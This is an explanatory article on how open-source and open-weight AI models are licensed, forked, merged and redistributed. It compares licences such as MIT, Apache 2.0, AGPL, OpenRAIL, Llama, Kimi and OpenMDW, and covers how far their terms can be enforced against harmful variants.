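# Open-source licensing and forking of advanced AI software: effects on safety auditing, accountability and control

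## What is licensed in an AI system and what counts as a fork

Open-source software is software that anyone may run, study, change and pass on. The owner grants those rights in a licence included with the files, so anyone who follows its terms doesn't have to ask permission. Programmers have shared software this way for decades, and AI developers now do the same with much of what they make, from small programs that let a model operate a computer to the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of large general-purpose models. Some of these projects aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do, though there is no agreement that anyone has released one.

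Licensing matters for safety because publishing a model's weights is hard to reverse. A laboratory that keeps its model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it, correct it, or turn it off. Once the laboratory publishes the weights, other people have complete working copies that they can alter and redistribute. The licence is then one of the few means the developer still has to influence how the model is used. How much influence it provides depends partly on which part of the system it covers.

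### The parts of a system

An ordinary program is mostly source code, and one licence usually covers all of it. An AI system has more parts, and they differ in kind. According to Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness*, there is now a consensus that the key elements are training data, the code for training and running the system, and the model's parameters, a term that includes the weights. For a system that acts as well as answers, it helps to list five:

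- The training data is the text, images and other material the model learns from. Other people often own much of it, in which case the developer may have no right to license it onward.
- The training code filters that data and carries out the training.
- The weights are the result, typically billions of numbers in a set of files.
- The inference code loads the weights and computes an output from an input.
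- The agent program runs the model in a loop and gives it tools such as a browser or a command line. OpenClaw is a well-known open-source example.

Each part may have its own licence, and a commercial product can contain many parts. The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026), a legal briefing, describes products that typically combine a vendor's own code with open-source libraries, open models and outside services. Together, their terms form the licence stack. Safeguards are also spread across the parts. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in its weights, while a rule that a person must approve each command before it runs is part of the agent program. Someone can remove either safeguard without removing the other, and the two acts fall under different licences.

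Copyright developed around things people write, and it is unsettled whether it covers model weights, which are numbers computed by a machine. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, says weights may be free "by their nature" or may need a licence or other legal instrument to make them free. If they are free by nature, a copyright licence on them would have little legal effect.

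The licences fall into three families. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows almost any reuse if the copier keeps the copyright and licence notices. A copyleft licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to provide its source code under the same terms. The Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007), or AGPL, is a copyleft licence designed for software on network servers. A use-restricted licence forbids named uses or users and requires recipients to pass on the same restrictions.

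### Open-weight and open source

People use "open source" loosely for any model they can download. The Open Source Initiative tried to standardise the meaning in 2024 with version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. The definition starts from four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Licences that restrict use don't grant the first freedom, even if the files circulate freely. The definition does allow copyleft licences, which require modified versions to carry the original terms.

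The harder requirement concerns what the developer has to hand over. For an ordinary program, that is the source code, the form a programmer would want for making changes. For a machine-learning system, the Open Source Initiative lists the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and what it calls data information, which must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. The data information includes a full description of all the training data (where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it), a list of the publicly available data and where to get it, and a list of the data that third parties supply, for a fee or otherwise. These requirements apply even to a developer that claims only that its weights are open source.

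*The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, does not require all the raw training data to be public, a compromise it attributes to the legal and ethical complexities of sharing data. As a result, an outsider cannot always repeat the training run exactly, even for a system that meets the definition. There is also a safety argument against requiring more. In a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), a United Nations University report by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, two Asian Development Bank officials warn that full openness of training data and weights may bring risks of misuse.

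Most well-known downloadable models do not meet the definition of open source AI. The Decoder reported that many, including Meta's Llama, fell short when the definition came out. A model whose weights anyone can download is more accurately called open-weight, a term that implies nothing about data, training code or terms. An open-weight model can have an ordinary open-source licence on its weights and still not be open source AI if nobody outside the company knows what went into it.

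The terms also vary among models that share the same label. According to The Legal 500, some of Alibaba's Qwen models use the unmodified Apache 2.0 licence, while Moonshot's Kimi K2 uses a modified MIT licence with extra requirements for certain very large commercial deployments. Terms can change between releases of a model, so a lawyer's approval of one release does not cover the next.

### Three senses of "fork"

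On GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, a fork is a copy of a repository (a project's files and their history of changes) under another user's account. Users can make one with a click, whether to prepare a change they hope to send back, to keep a copy, or for no particular reason. A high fork count therefore means that many people copied the code, whether or not they run changed versions of it.

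In the older sense, a fork occurs when some of the people involved in a project, or outsiders, take the code in their own direction, with their own name, maintainers and releases. An open-source licence permits this in advance. The two versions diverge until a fix written for one no longer works in the other, and each then depends on its own maintainers to notice faults.

Models brought a third sense, the variant, and people produce variants in at least four ways:

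1. *Fine-tuning* continues the training of existing weights on new data. It usually costs a tiny fraction of the original training, and it can add a skill or remove a safeguard.
2. *Merging* combines the weights of two or more models. The simplest recipe is a weighted average: for weights θ₁ and θ₂ of the same shape, the merged model has weights αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, with α between 0 and 1. Other recipes stack layers taken from different models. No further training is necessary.
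3. *Compression* makes the model smaller, for instance by storing each number with fewer digits, so that it runs on cheaper hardware.
4. *Distillation* trains a second model, the student, to imitate the outputs of the first. The student can start from weights of its own, and then it contains none of the original's numbers at all.

Distillation is the method that fits the word "fork" least well. A copyright-based licence applies when someone copies the work, and a distiller who only collects a model's answers may never copy the weights. The other methods all start with a copy, but they still differ from forking code. A code repository normally records who changed which lines, whereas a file of weights has no such record. Subtracting one version of the weights from another gives billions of small differences that no reader can interpret by eye.

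### OpenCog and Hyperon

OpenCog is a useful example because its developers set out to build AGI and published their code as they went. The project began in 2008, when Ben Goertzel's team released large parts of an earlier system, the Novamente Cognition Engine, as open source (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023, *OpenCog Hyperon*). A notice in OpenCog's original repository says that AGI is a stated goal of the project and that the code is "very far from that". The maintainers declared that repository obsolete in 2021 and moved the active parts elsewhere. The surviving core, AtomSpace, is a database that stores knowledge as a graph. OpenCog listed it as active and supported as of 2025.

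AtomSpace's GitHub page shows 252 forks. One of them, under the account yenat, has the automatic label "forked from opencog/atomspace" and an introduction quite different from the one in AtomSpace's own repository. This is a fork in the weakest sense, a copy that is unchanged or has diverged slightly from the original.

Hyperon is harder to classify. SingularityNET, which Goertzel heads, develops it separately. Hyperon keeps OpenCog's name and theories of cognition, but Goertzel and colleagues call it a "mostly from-the-ground-up" rewrite. It looks like a split judging by the people involved, but much less like one under copyright, which protects code, not ideas. The old code's licence terms bind Hyperon only where its developers reused that code. The project reached an alpha release in November 2025, according to Mitchell (2025), in *SingularityNET launches open-source AI platforms to decentralise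 development*.

The main repositories have different licences. An early message on the opencog-dev mailing list favoured licensing OpenCog's core under the AGPL, a copyleft licence, with an exception allowing modules under other licences, such as Apache 2.0, to link to the core libraries. It also proposed that contributors share their copyright with a single institute, which could then offer the core on proprietary terms to companies such as Novamente. Ecosyste.ms' *opencog/atomspace*, an entry in an index of public repositories, classes AtomSpace's current licence file only as "other". A standard licence with an added exception could well produce that label, but confirming this requires reading the file.

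Ecosyste.ms' *trueagi-io/hyperon-experimental* lists the permissive MIT licence for Hyperon's main repository, which holds the interpreter for its programming language, MeTTa. Open Hub's *metta-wam* lists an alternative MeTTa interpreter under the LGPL, a milder copyleft licence, with an exception of its own. For the Distributed Atomspace, the component meant for very large knowledge bases, Ecosyste.ms' *singnet/das* shows a readme and a changelog but no licence as of March 2026. Without a licence, copyright law by default reserves copying and modification to the owner, even when the code is publicly visible. The record does not show that one permissive licence covers all of Hyperon's parts, although someone assembling a system from them could easily assume so.

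### How far open-weight models trail

OpenCog and Hyperon are small projects, but licensing matters more when the systems people can download are more capable, and by 2026 those systems were close to the best available. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models had trailed the most capable closed models by four months on average. The gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The dated list in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows that the group's previous estimate, from October 2025, was about three months.

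CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated a longer lag of about eight months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Both figures can be right, because CAISI judged one model on its own set of benchmarks, while Epoch averaged over the leading models.

The most relevant figures for safety concern cyberattack skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on short, narrow tasks, and about as well as one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks, a lag of four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. In October 2026, Epoch put the cyber lag of the newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months. It is hard to infer a trend from these results, because AISI saw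 the cyber gap narrow while Epoch's general gap grew slightly.

Test scores may also overstate how good open models are. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores, in ways benchmarks miss. The effective lag would then be somewhat longer, but a capability that first appears in a closed product would still reach a file that anyone can keep and change within months, probably well under a year.

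### An invented case

The invented example below follows one chain of copies to make the difficulties easier to understand. Every step in it is technically ordinary.

A hypothetical laboratory trains a general-purpose model with 3×10²⁴ arithmetic operations. This is a little less than Epoch AI's estimates for two recent open-weight models, 4.2×10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 5.8×10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5. The laboratory publishes the weights under Apache 2.0 and an agent program under the MIT licence. It keeps its training data and code private, so the release is open-weight but does not meet the Open Source AI Definition, even though both licences are standard open-source ones.

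A modifier downloads the weights and fine-tunes them until the model no longer refuses harmful requests. This takes 3×10²⁰ operations, one ten-thousandth as many as the original training. The modifier uploads the variant to a public hosting site and leaves the licence field empty.

A third person wants to combine the variant's compliance with another model's skills. The other model has a use-restricted licence, which forbids a list of harmful uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the list. The third person merges the two and posts the result. The merged weights descend from one model under Apache 2.0, one variant with no stated terms, and one model whose terms forbid some of the things the variant was changed to do.

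A company then sells access to the merged model over the internet, and its customers never receive the weights. Other people download the same files and run the model on their own machines, where neither the company nor the laboratory can see what they ask it to do.

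## Working out who may modify, fork and redeploy a system

Each person in that chain needed permission for what they did with each part of the system, and the permission had to come from several owners. Checking whether they had it takes five steps:

1. List the parts of the system and, for a merged model, every model that went into it.
2. Find the licence text for the exact version of each part.
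3. Write down which acts each licence permits, to whom, and on what conditions. Note which act triggers each condition. Some apply when a person hands over a copy, others when they run a service or merely use the model.
4. Note what would end the permission.
5. Check whether one person can meet all the conditions together while doing what they plan to do.

Finding the licence text that applies to a system takes care. The French company Mistral released two coding models on the same day in December 2025. Willison (2026), in *7 posts tagged "janky-licenses"*, notes that the smaller one, Devstral Small 2, has the ordinary Apache 2.0 licence, whereas Devstral 2 has a modified MIT licence that excludes large companies. Licences can also change between versions of older software. Redis, a widely used database, returned to an open-source licence with version 8.0 in May 2025. Some models on Hugging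 Face, the main site for sharing weights, have no licence text.

The terms can also depend on how someone obtains a model. Databricks, a cloud data company, offers Moonshot's Kimi models as a service, and its terms forbid customers from using the models or their outputs to build a competing AI system. Moonshot's own licences for Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 contain no such ban, so a company that downloads the weights itself is not bound by it.

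According to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models in May 2026 and found 40 that were not closed. Of those, 20 were "open weights" and 20 were only "weights available", a label for models whose terms may restrict what people do with them.

### MIT, Apache 2.0 and the AGPL

The MIT licence is a few sentences long. AboutCode's database entry *Modified MIT License* reproduces its wording, along with the paragraph that Moonshot added for Kimi K2. The standard part gives "any person obtaining a copy" the right to "use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" the software. The only condition is that copies and substantial portions of the software must include the copyright notice and the permission notice. The standard licence does not require people to mark their changes or prohibit any kind of use. Someone who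 deletes the approval step from an MIT-licensed agent program and republishes it still complies with the licence if they keep the notices.

Apache 2.0 gives similar freedom but sets more conditions. Anyone who distributes a copy must include the licence, keep the existing notices, carry over the contents of any NOTICE file, and mark the files they changed. The marks are of some use to an auditor, who can see which files are no longer the original, but they don't have to describe the changes. Someone who trained away a model's refusals, for example, doesn't have to mention it. None of these conditions applies to a company that only runs the model on its own servers, because it doesn't distribute a copy.

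Apache 2.0 also has an express patent licence. Each contributor permits use of any patents that their contribution would otherwise infringe. A user who files a lawsuit claiming that the software infringes a patent loses this licence but keeps the copyright licence.

Unlike Apache 2.0, the AGPL can require companies that run software for others to share its source code. Under section 13, anyone who modifies an AGPL program and lets others interact with it remotely must offer those users the modified source code free of charge. If a company takes an AGPL agent program, removes the rule that a person must approve each command, and sells access to the result, its users are entitled to the altered code and can see that the rule has been removed. Section 13 doesn't require a company to give outsiders the code if it modifies the program only for its own staff or runs an unmodified copy.

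Section 13's meaning for weights is much less clear. The AGPL defines source code as the form people prefer for making changes. For a model, that could be the weights themselves, since fine-tuning starts from them, or it could be the training data and code. A company that hosts a fine-tuned AGPL model would have to let users download its weights under the narrow reading, and its training set as well under the broad one.

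### OpenRAIL and Llama

Unlike those three licences, the OpenRAIL family, which came into use with image and language models in 2022, restricts harmful use. Its main versions list forbidden uses, such as exploiting minors or spreading false information to harm people. Anyone who passes on the model or a derivative must include those restrictions as an enforceable term in their agreement with the recipient, who must do the same when passing it on.

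Two definitions make OpenRAIL apply more widely than Apache 2.0. In the version that Stability AI's Stable Diffusion made popular, "distribution" includes offering the model as a hosted service, so a company that does this must pass on the use restrictions even if it never releases the weights. "Derivatives" include models trained to imitate the original, as in distillation. The same version also asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest release, an unusual term that would matter if the release fixed a dangerous fault. All of this still depends on people passing the terms on. The restrictions also apply to uses, so a model that no longer refuses harmful requests does not in itself break the licence.

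Meta's licence for its Llama models combines restrictions on harmful use with restrictions on competitors. According to TechTarget, it limits commercial use above certain user thresholds, forbids using Llama to train competing models, and restricts where and for what purposes the models can be used. The user threshold is 700 million monthly users, which only a handful of Meta's rivals could reach. From Llama 3.1 onwards, Meta relaxed the training ban to let people use Llama to improve other models if the new model's name begins with "Llama". The licence incorporates a separate acceptable use policy, which contains the restrictions on harmful use. If a user breaches the licence, Meta can terminate it, and the user must then delete the model.

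Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that use-based restrictions may be well intended but are hard to interpret, and that unfamiliar custom licences create a legal risk which ordinary open-source licences do not. This weakens the safety case for such restrictions, because a careful company may avoid a model if it can't tell whether its medical chatbot is forbidden, while someone with criminal plans has no reason to read the licence. Some developers have dropped the restrictions. DeepSeek, for example, included them in early releases but later moved to the MIT licence.

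### Terms that protect revenue

Other developers have added restrictions, but mostly to protect their income. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence's wording plus one paragraph. That paragraph requires commercial products that use the model or a derivative to "prominently display" the name Kimi K2 in their interface if they have more than 100 million monthly active users or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue. Software whose licence makes users show the maker's brand is called "badgeware". In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, Maffulli (2025) asked open-source lawyers for their views on the Kimi K2 licence and reported that people on various forums already considered it incompatible with the Open Source Definition, the Open Source Initiative's criteria for judging licences.

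Mistral's license for Devstral 2, as Willison quotes it, says a company may not "exercise any rights under this license" if its worldwide revenue exceeded 20 million dollars in the preceding month. The restriction also covers modified and combined versions, including those made by others, so an employee of such a company has no more right to use a third party's fine-tune of Devstral 2 than to use the original.

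Moonshot AI's next licence, published with the *Kimi-K3* weights in July 2026, restricts a different group of licensees. A licensee needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it runs a "Model as a Service" business and it and its affiliates have taken in more than 20 million dollars over any 12 consecutive months. The licence defines such a business as one that gives outsiders access to a model with "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". Products that only embed the model in a specific feature don't count, nor do services that relay requests to someone else's servers. Internal use is exempt, as is use through Moonshot's official products or certified partners.

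All three licences use a figure of 20 million dollars, but each applies it to a different measure of revenue. In Kimi K2 it is a product's monthly revenue. In Devstral 2 it is a whole company's monthly revenue, or 240 million dollars a year. In Kimi K3's hosting clause it is the yearly revenue of a company and its affiliates, from any source. Read literally, the K3 clause also covers uses other than hosting, because a large host needs the agreement before it uses the model "for any commercial purpose".

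Interconnected, a blog that analysed the licence on the day the weights came out, called the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Willison counted seven providers offering Kimi K3 that same day through OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different hosts, so hosts seem to have accepted the terms or found a way around them.

License terms based on revenue restrict different users than terms based on harm. Under Kimi K3's license, a large cloud company with good abuse monitoring needs Moonshot's signature. A criminal group with no declared income may download the model, fine-tune away its refusals and share the result free of charge, subject only to a general duty to comply with the law, which already applied to it. Under OpenRAIL, the cloud company doesn't need a signature, and the criminal group breaches the license as soon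 as it uses the model for a forbidden purpose.

A revenue term can still give someone a means of control by accident. Interconnected points out that an American host of earlier Kimi models could simply download the files, and it is unclear whether courts would let the US government prohibit that. A contract with Moonshot is a transaction with a foreign company, so it would fall more clearly under sanctions or the Commerce Department's rules on foreign technology suppliers. Moonshot could also write safety conditions into the contract, though the public licence doesn't require it to. Both kinds of control apply only to hosts above the threshold.

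### Whether an owner can take permission back

A developer that discovers a dangerous capability after releasing a system under Apache 2.0 cannot revoke the licence, because the copyright grant is explicitly perpetual and irrevocable. The AGPL's grant is irrevocable as long as the user meets its conditions. A user who breaks them loses the licence but may be able to regain it after correcting the breach. OpenRAIL's main versions also describe the copyright grant as irrevocable, so the developer can object to a forbidden use but cannot recall the model from everyone else.

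The MIT licence doesn't say that it is irrevocable, and lawyers disagree about whether an owner could therefore withdraw it. The Open Source Initiative's licence committee withdrew from consideration an "Irrevocable MIT License", apparently meant to close this gap, according to minutes of a December 2025 board meeting. A court might well protect people who had relied on the original grant, so a developer couldn't count on revoking MIT permission in an emergency. Like the MIT licence, Kimi K3's licence has no termination clause. Devstral 2's permission, by contrast, can lapse without any action by Mistral if a company's monthly revenue exceeds the licence's limit.

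A developer can always choose different terms for the next version, but this doesn't change the terms of existing copies. As Dolan (2026) put it in *For Approval* when a reviewer suggested rewording a model licence already in use, released models "keep the license text they shipped with".

### OpenMDW and the Open Source Initiative's review

The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, argues in *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025) that neither software licences nor restrictive model licences suited machine-learning models. OpenMDW is short for Open Model, Data and Weights. Copyright, patent and database law may apply differently to each part of a release. Caldeira (2025), in *Simplifying AI Model Licensing with OpenMDW*, describes the older approach, in which a publisher works out an appropriate licence for each type of component. Mike Dolan, a lawyer at the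 Linux Foundation, told the Open Source Initiative that academic researchers who tried this found it confusing and asked for one licence that would cover everything.

OpenMDW lets recipients "deal in the Model Materials without restriction" under copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights. Because it covers whatever rights the publisher has, it does not depend on the unsettled question of whether anyone can hold copyright in weights. People who redistribute the materials must keep the agreement and the notices of origin. The licence imposes no restrictions on outputs, a point that software licences leave open. It also omits Apache 2.0's requirement to mark changes, which makes compliance easier but removes one of the few ways a recipient could tell an altered model from the original.

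The Linux Foundation (2026) announced version 1.1 of the OpenMDW license on 28 May 2026 and said that the chipmaker NVIDIA planned to use it for future releases in four model families. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026), a post on the project's own blog, reports that 12 publishers had 48 groups of models under one version or the other by the end of August.

Under version 1.0, a user who sued over a claim that the model infringed a patent lost the licence. The only substantive change in version 1.1 extends this to copyright suits, unless the user is responding to a suit that the other side started. Dolan submitted version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative for approval on 13 August, and most of the argument that followed was about this clause.

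Fontana (2026) imagined an open-source programmer who finds that a model's output copies their code. If the programmer sues, the clause ends their rights to the model and to any related code under the same licence. Fontana could think of no approved licence that worked this way. Pamela Chestek, another open-source lawyer, argued that patents were a poor precedent because people can infringe a patent without knowing it exists, while copyright infringement requires copying. The clause could therefore make an innocent party give something up in order to sue a deliberate infringer.

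Dolan answered that the injured programmer could still sue and win every remedy. The programmer would lose only the right to keep using a model they were calling unlawful, and he saw no reason why they would want to use it. His example was SCO, a company that claimed the Linux kernel infringed its rights while still distributing it. He also cited an OCLC licence, approved years earlier, that ends when a user brings an intellectual property claim. Rudin (2026) added that licences for technical specifications had contained similar clauses since 2009, though nobody had submitted those for approval. Fontana corrected himself to note that patent clauses also vary, since a patent suit ends only the patent licence under Apache 2.0 but ends the copyright licence too under the Mozilla Public License 2.0.

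Dolan's answer assumes that people keep a model only to build on it. Kevin Fleming, another participant, raised a reason that matters more for auditing. A programmer can read source code to see whether it contains their work, but can't read a file of weights and has to run the model instead (Fleming, 2026). Fleming later argued that the clause would take away the right to run the model once the suit began, and that the same would apply to any expert the programmer hired, because the clause covers anyone who "voluntarily participates" in the case. A court could order access, but the programmer would have to gather most of the evidence before filing. Fontana quoted another participant, who complained that without a definition of "participate" the clause might even cover witnesses and jurors.

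The reviewers also disputed which files a lawsuit would affect. Fontana observed that "Model Materials" can include several models, perhaps on different sites, so a claim about one might end a person's rights to the documentation of others. Chestek objected to a paragraph that makes users "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights. She feared that a court could treat this as a duty, and that users who failed to meet it might lose the licence. Dolan replied that the paragraph only allocates risk. Chestek was open to approving version 1.0 if the Linux Foundation fixed that paragraph, but opposed version 1.1 because of the copyright clause.

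The Open Source Initiative had few precedents for licences designed for AI. Its committee had welcomed its first "serious" one, ModelGo, only the previous December, according to the minutes of the *2025-12-19 Board Meeting* (2025). McCoy Smith, a board member, explained in a message quoted by Fontana that such licences must satisfy both the Open Source Definition and the Open Source AI Definition. The committee makes a recommendation and the board votes on it. The review list carried 102 messages between the submission and the end of August. On 16 September the organisation's newsletter, *Linux's 35th Anniversary and the Open Frontier* (2026), mentioned that the organisation had encouraged the submission and warned that rethinking licences for AI would be messy, but it reported no decision.

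The table compares the terms. "Host" here means to run the model or program for others.

| Licence | Who may modify | Who may host | What must go with a copy | Terms on harm | How permission can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Anyone | Anyone | Copyright and permission notices | None | No clause on revocation |
| Apache 2.0 | Anyone | Anyone | Licence, notices, marks on changed files | None | Irrevocable, but a patent suit ends the patent licence |
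| AGPLv3 | Anyone | Anyone, but users of a modified version must get an offer of its source | Same licence, source code | None | Breach, with a chance to correct it |
| OpenRAIL (main versions) | Anyone, outside the forbidden uses | Same, with the restrictions in the customer terms | Licence, notices, use restrictions | List of forbidden uses | Irrevocable copyright grant, limited to permitted uses |
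| Llama | Anyone below the user threshold, with some exclusions by place and use | Same | Agreement, notices, "Llama" in the name of derived models | Acceptable use policy | Meta may terminate for breach |
| Kimi K2 | Anyone | Anyone, but large products must display the name | Notices, including the display clause | None | No clause on revocation |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone, but large hosting businesses need an agreement for commercial use | Businesses above 20 million dollars a year need an agreement | Notices, including the revenue terms | General duty to obey the law | No termination clause |
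| Devstral 2 | Companies with up to 20 million dollars in monthly revenue | Same | Notices; the revenue cap follows derivatives | None in the revenue clause | Lapses when revenue passes the cap |
| OpenMDW-1.1 | Anyone | Anyone | Agreement and notices of origin | None | A patent or copyright suit over the materials, unless in response to one |

### Whether the terms fit together

Licences are compatible if a person can obey all of them at once when distributing the combined work. Permissive licences rarely cause trouble, because they essentially require only that notices be kept, and one work can carry many notices. Copyleft licences often conflict with use-restricted ones. The AGPL forbids anyone to impose further restrictions on the rights it grants, and lets recipients remove any that someone has added. OpenRAIL requires the distributor to add binding restrictions, so nobody can comply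 with both licences for a single work. Kimi K3's revenue clause would conflict with the AGPL in the same way.

The licences conflict only if the parts form one work. If an AGPL agent program sends requests to a separate OpenRAIL model, each licence may well apply only to its own part, much as a browser and a website can have different terms. A merged model can't be separated this way, because each of its weights may be a blend of weights from two parent models.

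Even branding terms can conflict. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, requires in its licence that the name of any distributed model trained or improved with its materials begin with "MiniMax". Meta's current terms require the same for "Llama", so a merged model covered by both can't comply with both.

Ordinary bundles are easier to work out, because the original owner's permission survives repackaging. Dolan argued that if a publisher includes someone else's MIT-licensed tool in a release and labels the whole package OpenMDW, recipients still have the MIT permission for the tool, because the MIT licence grants it directly to anyone with a copy. Chestek agreed that the MIT licence remains valid but thought the publisher might still add its own terms, so that a user who broke them would lose permission to use the rest of the package.

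### The invented case

The laboratory in the earlier example published its weights under Apache 2.0, which allowed the modifier to train away the refusals and share the result. The modifier still had to include the licence, keep the notices and mark the changed files. An empty licence field on the hosting site breaks no rule if the download meets these requirements. If it doesn't, the upload breaches Apache 2.0, but for reasons unrelated to safety.

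The empty license field causes a separate problem for the third person, who made the merged model. Apache 2.0 doesn't automatically cover a modifier's own changes, so the laboratory's permission covers only the original model. If copyright applies to weights at all, the modifier keeps the rights to whatever is new in the variant. The third person needs to ask the modifier for permission, or can cheaply repeat the fine-tuning on the laboratory's original model.

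The other parent model's use-restricted licence is compatible with the laboratory's Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people release modified versions under different terms if they meet its conditions. The third person can therefore release the merged model with both the list of forbidden uses and the Apache notices. If they label it only "Apache 2.0", they breach the use-restricted licence, and people who download the model don't gain the wider permission, because the third person had no right to grant it.

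The more serious conflict is between the second parent model's list of forbidden uses and the variant's purpose. If the list covers only uses, making and posting the merged model may be lawful, but anyone who uses it as the modifier intended will break the terms.

The company that sells access hands out no copies, so it owes its customers no Apache notices for the model and no MIT notices for the agent program. Its duties under the use-restricted licence depend on whether that licence counts hosting as distribution. If it does, as in OpenRAIL, the company must write the forbidden uses into its customer terms. If the laboratory had chosen the AGPL for the agent program, the company would also have to offer users the source of any version it had modified. The company would need an agreement with Moonshot if the second parent had been Kimi K3 and its own yearly revenue passed 20 million dollars,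 regardless of how well it screened its customers.

People who run the merged model at home have the fewest duties. They are allowed to use it for anything not on the list of prohibited uses, but they may not know the list exists if the third person left it out of the upload.

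## Enforcing licence terms against a harmful fork

If someone ignores a licence, its terms matter only if the owner can persuade a court to act. For that the owner has to show four things:

1. The licence rests on a legal right, either copyright or a contract.
2. The defendant broke one of its terms.
3. The defendant is a known person or company within the court's reach.
4. The court can order something that would change what happens.

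Software companies regularly go to court over ordinary licences, but developers of AI models have hardly tried to enforce theirs this way. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, knew of no developer that had sued over terms on responsible use, although there had been obvious opportunities. For example, licences for openly available image generators such as Stable Diffusion almost always forbid making sexual images of real people without their consent, but many people made them anyway.

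### Whether anyone owns the weights

Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that US copyright probably doesn't cover model weights. Copyright requires a human author. In its 2023 guidance on AI-generated works, the US Copyright Office said that a person must have exercised "creative control" over the work, and it compared a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to training, because developers choose the data and the method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. They also argue that weights are functional, since a set of weights is in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and US copyright excludes any procedure, process or method of operation.

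Henderson and Lemley distinguish weights from compiled programs. A compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, so the compiled file still contains the programmer's expression, but weights have no human-written original of that kind. This responds to an argument an owner could make, that a compiled program is also a file of numbers nobody wrote by hand, and that US courts have treated copying one as infringement since the 1980s.

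A developer might instead claim copyright in its selection of training data. This is difficult in the United States because there is no separate database right and taking everything available on the internet isn't a creative selection. The developer would also have to argue that the weights contain the training data. Authors who sue AI companies make the same argument, so a developer has little reason to support it.

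In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) also think copyright is unlikely to cover weights, but note that there is no settled precedent. An owner who sued today would be asking the court to decide whether it does.

The code around the weights is easier to protect by copyright because people usually wrote it. The copyright holder of an AGPL agent program could sue a company for ordinary copyright infringement if it withheld the source of its modified version. Copyright in the inference code is less useful, since anyone can load the same weights with different software.

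### What a contract can do

A model's owner can sue for breach of contract even without copyright in the model. Anyone who downloads Llama from Meta's official page must first click to accept the terms, and Meta can argue that by clicking, the user promised to follow them. US courts generally enforce online terms if the user had reasonable notice of them.

Unlike copyright, which binds everyone, a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. People regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing, and someone who downloads such a copy may not have agreed to any terms. US courts are also sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, as Chae and colleagues point out. In the invented case, the owner of the second parent model might have a contract claim against the person who left out the list of forbidden uses, but probably not against the people who ran the merged model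 at home.

Federal law may also override the contract. The Copyright Act cancels, or "preempts", state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and contracts are a matter of state law. Federal appeals courts disagree about when this applies to contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence that forbade commercial use of a database, because a contract between two parties isn't equivalent to copyright. In *Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit refused to let a lyrics website use its terms of service to stop Google from copying lyrics that the website didn't own. A California district court went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), holding that X's terms against collecting and selling public posts would create a private copyright system in conflict with the one Congress enacted.

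Safety terms have a better chance than commercial ones of surviving a claim that copyright law preempts them. A ban on using a model's outputs to train a competitor is close to a ban on copying, and Henderson and Lemley consider it the least likely to hold up. A ban on impersonating people protects privacy rather than copyright, so a court may well treat it as a different kind of right. Henderson and Lemley expect narrow, specific safety terms to be the most enforceable, but only against users who agreed to them.

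Other laws probably won't help where licence terms fail. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the federal anti-hacking statute, and Henderson and Lemley doubt that it covers someone who fine-tunes away the safeguards of a model they were free to download. In the Copyright Office's view, fine-tuning around safeguards isn't illegal circumvention of copy protection. Trade secret law requires secrecy, which is hard to claim for published weights.

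### Conditions and promises

If a court accepts that the owner has copyright, the owner must then identify a broken term, and what it can claim depends on the kind of term. A condition limits the permission itself, so someone who breaks it is copying without permission and infringes the copyright. A covenant is a promise separate from the permission, so breaking it leaves the permission in place and gives the owner only a contract claim.

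The leading US case on this difference for open-source licences is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). Robert Jacobsen managed a project that published free software for controlling model trains. Its licence let people copy and change the files provided that they kept the credits and described their changes. Matthew Katzer's company used some of the files in a commercial product without doing so. The trial court thought that Jacobsen had at most a contract claim, but the Federal Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the terms were enforceable copyright conditions. This matters to people who give software away, because they would struggle to prove that a breach of contract had cost them money.

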